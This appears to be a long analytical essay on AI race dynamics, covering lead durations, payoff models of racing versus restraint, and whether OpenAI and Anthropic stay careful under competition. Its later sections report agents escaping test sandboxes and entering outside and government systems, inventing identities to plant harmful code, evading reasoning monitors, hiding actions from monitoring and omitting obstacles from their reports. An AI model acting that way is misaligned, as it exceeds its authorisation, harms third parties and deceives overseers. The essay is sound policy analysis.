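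An intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its only rival when its AI systems begin to make its research five times as fast, while the rival continues at the old pace. Over the next four months, the leader makes what would once have been 20 months of progress and the rival makes four, so the lead grows from four months of progress to 20.

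If a rival is four months behind the leader and both speed up fivefold at the same moment, the rival reaches the leader's old position in about 24 days. The leader has moved ahead by the same amount in that time, so the gap is still four months of progress at the old pace.

A third possibility is that the rival speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader did. It gets there after four months, by which time it is 20 months of progress behind. The gap then stays constant, and the rival reaches every new level four calendar months after the leader. Twenty months is within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought a country needed for military dominance, but the leader would have only four months to put each discovery to use before the rival made it too.

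These cases assume a constant speed-up, whereas in an intelligence explosion research would keep getting faster. That happens only if AI speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of systems takes 50% more work to develop than the one before. If each generation also makes the work 80% faster, the next takes about 17% less time to develop. If it makes the work only 20% faster, the next takes 25% more time.

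Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find arguments on both sides. Additional chips and data seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to extend the frontier than to catch up with it. But better algorithms may not face the same limits, and AI systems might use them to find even better ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had not seen AI double the company's pace for a sustained period, which suggests that a fivefold speed-up is still some way off.

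A very fast takeoff would also make it harder for the first developer to keep control. Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, writes that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects disaster, because nobody could correct the system at one level of capability before it reached a far higher one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a developer that loses control of its AI has no strategic advantage. So the first AI is most likely to be able to dominate the world in a fast takeoff, which is also when its developer is least likely to control it.

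### How long leads last

Recent leads have been short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

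A developer that is in first place for seven weeks doesn't necessarily have a seven-week lead, since two almost equal companies could take turns at the top. Public rankings may understate a lead, because a company can keep its best model to itself. But if open models stay about four months behind, stopping one or two rival companies would not achieve much, because within months anybody with enough chips could run a system as capable as the winner's first one.

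That system would no longer be the best in the world, but it might still be able to cause a catastrophe. In an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that a model "good enough" to design a new pathogen or carry out a crippling cyberattack will probably become available much faster than effective safeguards.

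A rival can also steal the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would protect a company from a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are usually thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. A more modest method is distillation, in which a competitor uses an ordinary customer account to collect a model's answers and trains its own model on them.

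The leading country could pull ahead again after a rival stole its model. Suppose that, in the first example, the rival is 12 months of progress behind after two months and then steals the leader's newest model, which closes the gap at once. Delaney notes that China has fewer chips and might not be able to compete even with the same models. If the stolen model makes the rival's research three times as fast while the leader's stays five times as fast, the leader gains two months of progress every month. Four months after the theft, the leader is eight months of progress ahead, unless the rival has stolen another model.

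A rival that can't keep up might try to slow the leader down. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions against American AI projects, from cyberattacks and cut cables to assassinations and missile strikes. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months. A delay that long would cancel a four-month lead.

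Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for these obstacles by changing the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lone racer may not get a decisive advantage, and the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because of the risks. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is still never the worse choice, because a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. When the rival holds back, holding back too is better only if racing alone is worth less than 3, perhaps because the lone racer might lose control.

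### Nuclear weapons and factories

In an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that even superintelligence probably would not let its owner conquer a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is fairly secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. Before nuclear weapons, a country in its position would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Even if AGI made the winner's economy enormously larger, the winner still could not invade a nuclear-armed rival without risking its own cities.

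Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake, and few things matter more to a government than its own survival.

The winner could escape this situation only with an almost perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon its rival could use in reply. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive. At 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would be 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance of retaliation. The winner couldn't test the plan in advance, so it would have little reason to trust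 these figures.

The weapons might not fail independently, since a cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them at once. Fearon therefore recommends isolating these systems much more strictly from outside networks. If AGI could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, countries could move them to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If it could shoot down every missile, countries could smuggle small nuclear devices into the winner's territory beforehand.

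LawAI thinks Aschenbrenner could be right that superintelligence would disable a rival's nuclear weapons, but is unsure. Rendall and colleagues object that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable, and cite a comparison with gorillas, who could hardly work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if people may imagine any capability, including control over foreign leaders' minds, no policy can protect anyone. Racing for such power would then make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

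If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would protect the world from a winner with bad aims, but they would also protect a careless latecomer. An American winner that could not disarm China could not force it to close its AGI projects. It would have to persuade China to stop or be able to withstand whatever China built. Nuclear weapons are of little use against a terrorist group with no territory to threaten, or against an AI that war would not deter.

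The winner would also need time to turn its discoveries into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a country is rather unlikely to convert advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The coalition's army in the Gulf War already had its superior equipment, whereas a country with a four-month lead in AI would have only the designs. It could still use software to sabotage its rivals without building factories.

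In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander contrasts the atomic bomb with the stealth bomber. The atomic bomb gave the United States a large lead over enemies who had only ordinary explosives, while the stealth bomber was only slightly harder to detect than the planes they already had. Alexander thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber except in the most extreme takeoffs, and that countries that fall behind can steal the technology and catch up. Nobody won the race for electricity or cars in a way that let them rule the world, and every developed country now has both.

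### Catastrophes that need no winner

AI could cause a catastrophe even if no developer gets a decisive advantage, nobody attacks anyone, and nobody wants the result. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process they call gradual disempowerment. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, each AI system may do what its owner wants, but competition leads people to rely on AI more and more, until they no longer control the institutions they live under. A company that insists on human managers might lose customers to one that has replaced them. A government that relies on machines for tax revenue and soldiers has less reason to listen to voters.

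The first developer's character would make little difference to this process. Even if the developer were careful and generous, its customers would still compete with one another, as would other developers' customers. It could slow them all down only if it could impose rules on everyone or if governments agreed on limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a related danger, in which rapid advances in AI cause a series of disruptions, each leaving society less able to deal with the next, until society collapses.

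Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will spread too slowly for anyone to win a race to AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. They expect companies and governments to adopt AI at a similarly slow pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a country whose hospitals, factories and army needed twenty years to adapt would gain little from being a few months ahead in the laboratory.

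Slow adoption would give legislators time to respond to gradual disempowerment, which can happen only as fast as people hand over their work. It would help less against an AI that escaped from its developer's data centre, or a criminal who downloaded an open model, since neither has to wait for organisations to change how they work. But a politician who considers AI a normal technology can't consistently use the race as a reason to neglect alignment. Alexander complains that many people dismiss the danger because AI is just another technology, then refuse to delay it for safety because the country that gets it first will win.

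## Whether careful developers stay careful under competition

The argument from care holds only if the developer keeps taking precautions when they put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best cases because both have put in writing what they would give up for safety, and they now compete for the same customers. Both have dropped or failed to keep important promises but have also stopped valuable work when their systems misbehaved.

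### OpenAI's early promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its new team for controlling superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a May 2024 press report that the company never kept this promise. The computing power a developer gives to safety research is a good measure of its care, because a chip that runs alignment experiments can't train the next product at the same time. But outsiders couldn't check how many chips the team was getting, so the promise put little pressure on OpenAI while there was still time to keep it.

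In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". If every leading developer made this promise and kept it, the race would end as soon as one such project got far enough ahead. However, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI. OpenAI was founded because its backers distrusted DeepMind, so it will not easily conclude that a competitor deserves its help.

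In April 2026 Altman published new principles for OpenAI that leave out both sharing progress and stepping aside for a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that they focus more on the present than on a future AGI. OpenAI must still keep the charter containing its old promise public. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed that its new for-profit company would publish the charter, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).

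OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, the sixth change in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Removing one word is weak evidence of what engineers do every day, but like the other two changes, it suggests that OpenAI now has fewer promises that could hold it back.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more detailed promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. It committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains an unconditional commitment to this.

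One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but they are much less likely to be persuaded when it is unclear whether one has.

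Another reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

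The new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the old pledge took no account of what other developers did. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this reason for building frontier AI in the first place, and now also gives it for not promising to stop.

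Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it expected competition to make the pledge harmful. No careless rival had yet forced it to choose, and the company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". Withdrawing it early was more honest than waiting until the pledge became difficult to keep and then breaking it. But it also means that the prospect of a close race was enough to change the policy of the company that had done most to advertise its caution.

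### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic would still delay development. The first case is when it has a clear lead, meaning that it has, or will soon have, a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

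Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

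None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The argument from care depends most on a developer holding back in that situation, which is likely when first place changes hands every few weeks. Even the promise about a clear lead depends on clear evidence about competitors, who may keep their best models secret. A developer that takes as much care as its lead allows behaves much like the leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which chooses its level of safety without having promised anything.

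In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, even if its policy doesn't require a pause. It already had this freedom, and the clarification doesn't commit the company to pausing. Later that month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision. It had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that the company broke its word. It also means that the original pledge was weaker than many people thought, because it did not commit Anthropic to staying careful if its rivals were careless.

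The old policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, including programs that screen users' requests and models' answers for dangerous material, and it found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But in May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, explaining that its models' abilities did not yet justify such protection. It has kept the safeguards so far, but it has withdrawn the promise it expected to be too expensive.

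In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and issues a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, welcomes these documents but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. Its main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything in their place.

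### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Later in 2026 OpenAI slowed down more visibly than any leading developer had promised to. In July a group of its agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece.

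The second trigger was a prediction about Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The written commitment seems to have worked as intended here, because OpenAI acted on preliminary test results before Astra had hurt anyone.

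On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold for longer. OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which requires roughly 20% more computing power than running the monitored models alone. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Mia Glaese, whom Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* describes as OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company would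 meet higher standards even when this affected the pace of its work.

OpenAI had to stop again a month later. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company paused the training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

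During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and blocked its models from the internet before it resumed training. The pause revealed faults that a developer in more of a hurry might have left in place. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

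That is limited reassurance. On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

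The two training pauses add up to 25 days, and each covered only part of OpenAI's work. Greenblatt's Plan C relies on a leader with a lead of two to nine months that is willing to spend much of it on safety. The pauses total less than half of even the shortest lead in that range. They show that a leading company can stop, but not whether it would stop for half a year.

Anthropic also reported, on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its own models broke into outside organisations during tests. Its policy no longer contained the general pledge to pause by then, so the halt was at the company's discretion. Anthropic did not lose the lead for long as a result, if at all. It released a new model in September, and by mid-November another of its models was first in a widely used ranking.

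### The model OpenAI did not release

The strongest evidence that a developer can stay careful under competition is OpenAI's decision in late September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI gave the milder explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

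OpenAI based this decision on internal tests, not on an accident involving GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision also put OpenAI at some disadvantage while its rivals were moving fast. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that before OpenAI had a replacement, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had come out at a lower price and overtaken it on the general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

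OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, which put OpenAI ahead of Google again but behind Anthropic. GPT-6.1 Astra isn't in this ranking, so we can't tell whether releasing it would have kept OpenAI ahead. At most, OpenAI lost some weeks of sales and prestige by holding it back, and it remained competitive.

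It is less clear whether the seven weeks made the release much safer. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own assessment that its two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was similar to this. The new models may still be much better than the rejected one, because OpenAI was comparing them with GPT-6 Astra. But in this respect they were worse than the model OpenAI was already selling.

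GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI had released publicly that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI called the accompanying safeguards its strongest yet. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge harder as models improve.

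OpenAI's decisions are consistent with a minimum standard near the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra. A company with such a standard will refuse to release a model that behaves much worse than its last one, but it may not wait for behaviour to improve as quickly as ability. In Carlsmith's terms, its capability frontier could move past its safety range while it still kept to the standard.

### Whether careful developers have fewer accidents

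In 2026 it was hard to see that developers known for caution had fewer accidents, as one would expect them to if care already made a large difference. Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached outside organisations during tests. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a broad review in July. In Australia, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research government spending on healthcare entered several government systems after it ran into obstacles. The authorities complained that OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*.

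We can't tell from these incidents which developer is safest. Several involved the same test contractor or a misconfigured test, so a company could have an incident because of someone else's mistake. A company that runs more agents will have more accidents, and one that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 organisations is partly a result of its search.

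A fairer comparison would put different developers' systems through the same tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 122 runs of its cybersecurity trials using agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, the agents took real actions that the researchers had not authorised. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to win over the person in charge of it. The institute found that some tasks were very difficult or impossible to complete as set, and that some agents that met an obstacle looked for a way round it outside the permitted limits. Because the figure combines the two companies' results, it can't be used to rank them, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to one of them.

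OpenAI first said that the agents that reached Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to their test. METR investigated and concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good result on their test by means nobody had intended, and METR did not describe a plan to seize power. Every leading developer trains its agents with rewards for completing tasks, which may explain why agents from different companies go wrong in similar ways.

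This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that builders using the same methods will get the same kind of system, whatever their intentions. But all these companies were working at a similar pace. Nobody has observed a leading developer spend twice as long as its rivals on each model, so the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about how much a developer would gain by doing so.

### Whether competition weeds out care

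Competition could make developers less careful as a group even if no individual developer changed its mind. Those that stop to investigate every warning fall behind and lose customers, researchers, and eventually influence to those that stop less often. When OpenAI announced its August pause, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, which was accelerating.

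The events of that autumn only partly fit this account. Two rivals overtook OpenAI's best model, but one of them was Anthropic, which had also interrupted its work for safety reasons. The more careful companies are still in the lead. The changes to OpenAI's charter principles and Anthropic's pledge better fit a different process, in which careful developers stay ahead by giving up the commitments that might have slowed them.

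Carelessness can slow a company down too. Suppose a careful company gets three serious warnings a year from its tests and stops for a month each time. A careless rival that ignores such warnings gains three months a year. If the rival then has one public accident a year, and the halted work, lost customers and official investigations set it back three months, it has gained nothing. If the accident sets it back only 25 days, as much as OpenAI's two pauses did, it still gains about two months. Whether ignoring warnings gives a company an advantage therefore depends on how often doing so leads to accidents, and how severely customers, courts and governments punish those accidents.

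Customers have reason to punish some kinds of carelessness. An agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done is less useful as well as dangerous, so OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may have been good business. In August, Altman suggested that confidence in the safety of powerful models would increasingly determine the pace of development, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. He also called for common industry standards, which would hold a careful company's competitors to the same precautions.

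The law puts some pressure on developers to stay careful. OpenAI's agreement with California leaves its nonprofit parent with the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, and gives both the same mission. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic counts this among the successes of its original policy. But requiring a company to publish its safety policy doesn't make the policy strict. If regulators can hold a company to what it publishes, its lawyers may even advise it to promise less.

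Investors could push developers to be more careful, because they dislike lawsuits and scandals, or less careful, because they dislike seeing a competitor's model at the top of the rankings for seven weeks. In mid-November Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was days away from listing its shares, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until the following year.

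All these pressures work best against failures that people can see and recover from. The July incident was embarrassing enough that one of the world's most valuable companies stopped training, and Hugging Face survived it. A developer close to AGI may instead have to decide how much to test a system it uses only internally, to build the next one. Customers wouldn't notice if it skipped a month of tests, and if the system then escaped the developer's control, courts and markets might have no chance to punish the mistake.

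## Whether rivals will race anyway and whether they could stop together

A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence regardless has a much stronger reason to race than one that expects the rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or dominate the United States. The government considers these outcomes as bad as losing control itself, so it builds the system because building carries a 10% chance of disaster and stopping carries a 20% chance.

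The answer reverses if the chance that China goes ahead is below 10%, and that chance depends partly on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, and may wrongly convince it that mutual restraint is impossible. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no government is ever certain of that. But a government might be nearly certain, and would still have to decide whether to race.

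### Two payoff tables

The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. The payoffs are:

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
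| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

(Katzke and Futerman's printed table seems to put the column player's payoff first. On the other reading, racing would never pay, which contradicts their text.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, a state that is sure its rival will show restraint does better by doing the same, because it gets 10 instead of the 2 it would get by racing. It races only if it fears that its rival will, since it would then get 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable outcomes, but both states much prefer mutual restraint.

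### The risk a lone racer runs

The two tables differ in the chance that a state racing alone loses control of what it builds. We can treat the prisoner's dilemma figures as the payoffs when the winner keeps control, and assume that any race, with one participant or two, carries a 10% risk of losing control and that both states score a loss of control at −10.

A state that races alone then expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. If both race, each expects 0.8. A state that holds back while its rival races expects −1, because an uncontrolled AI would destroy it too. So each state now prefers to restrain if the other does and to race if the other races, as in the trust dilemma, even though neither has become more generous or less afraid of the other. With a risk of 5%, racing alone would be worth 3.3, more than mutual restraint, and the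 game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general rule. Let W be how much better winning is than a world where nobody builds superintelligence, and D how much worse losing control is. If the risk of losing control is p, breaking a mutual pause is worth (1 − p)W − pD, so it pays only if

p < W/(W + D).

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, a state prefers a mutual pause only once the risk of losing control reaches 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the example above, winning alone is worth 1 more than mutual restraint and losing control is worth 13 less, so the threshold is 1/14, or about 7%.

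This rule doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state deciding whether to break a mutual pause has no racing rival to lose to. American fear of a Chinese victory, however strong, therefore can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make the United States more willing to race when it doubts that China will hold back.

A reader of the essay objected that the people in charge might value winning more than this suggests, because superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A ruler who thinks this way has a large W and would accept a higher risk. The rule also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a loser's AI could cause one too, restraint might be the best choice even against a rival that races.

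How much trust the two sides need in a trust dilemma depends on the figures assumed. Katzke and Futerman think even verification that is "far from perfect" could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than racing. On their figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. In the example with a 10% risk, it needs to be 82% sure, though raising the risk to 20% lowers that to 47%. At the 10% risk, a government could therefore prefer a mutual stop and still race because it was only 70% confident that its rival would stop.

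### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a model in which AGI is certain to arrive. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI and receives the larger reward for being first, while the other still gains something by adopting it.

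Two rival countries are likely to accelerate AGI development if the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. If the risks seem greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until the countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the danger. Common knowledge means that each side understands the risk, knows that the other understands it, and knows that the other knows this. Without it, two governments that both fear the danger could keep racing because each thinks the other is unconcerned.

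Somebody always builds AGI in this model, so cooperation can at most make the pace slower and safer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology as accumulating, and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates when a pause becomes worthwhile. Each state either pauses to make its system completely safe or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

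Suppose the two states are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82%, but it also takes on the 15% risk of losing control. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 from pausing, where C is how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe victory is. Racing is worse if C is above about 1.6, so each state will join a mutual pause if it puts C above that level. For a state to pause while its rival races, C has to reach about 8.9.

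The formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Race | C needed to join a mutual pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in a trust dilemma. Below the lower threshold, they race even though both know the danger. Uncertainty here has much the same effect as luck in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

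When one state has a lead, its example may not be enough to bring about a joint pause, which should worry people who rely on a careful leader. Suppose the lead is slightly larger than the advantage a racer gains by dropping its precautions. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the lower level, the leader will pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4, but the state that is behind won't join the pause until C exceeds about 3.6. If both put C at 2, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it.

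A mutual pause in this model only delays superintelligence, and one of the states still wins afterwards, so the winner's advantage affects the threshold. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody builds anything during a pause, so the fear of losing has no effect. An agreement to stop permanently would therefore be easier to keep than one to stop until the technology is safe, if both sides believed it was permanent. This model also assumes that both states agree on C and choose only once. Real governments could disagree about the danger, and a state that saw its rival cheating could respond.

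*The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven by the people who built the model, concedes that the major powers probably still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. It argues that the perceived drawbacks are growing, and cites open letters and opinion polls from 2023, an American executive order, international summits and new national safety institutes. But governments can also lose interest. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the American government set out to dismiss all its probationary employees, who included most of the federal staff working on AI, some of them on safety.

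### Whether China is racing

The American case for racing depends on the claim that China will not stop. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found no support for this in Chinese public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and resources. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour competition.

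Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) gave further reasons to doubt that a race had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and many companies published their models' weights. None of this would be likely in a race for military dominance. The United States also has not consistently behaved as if it were in such a race. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

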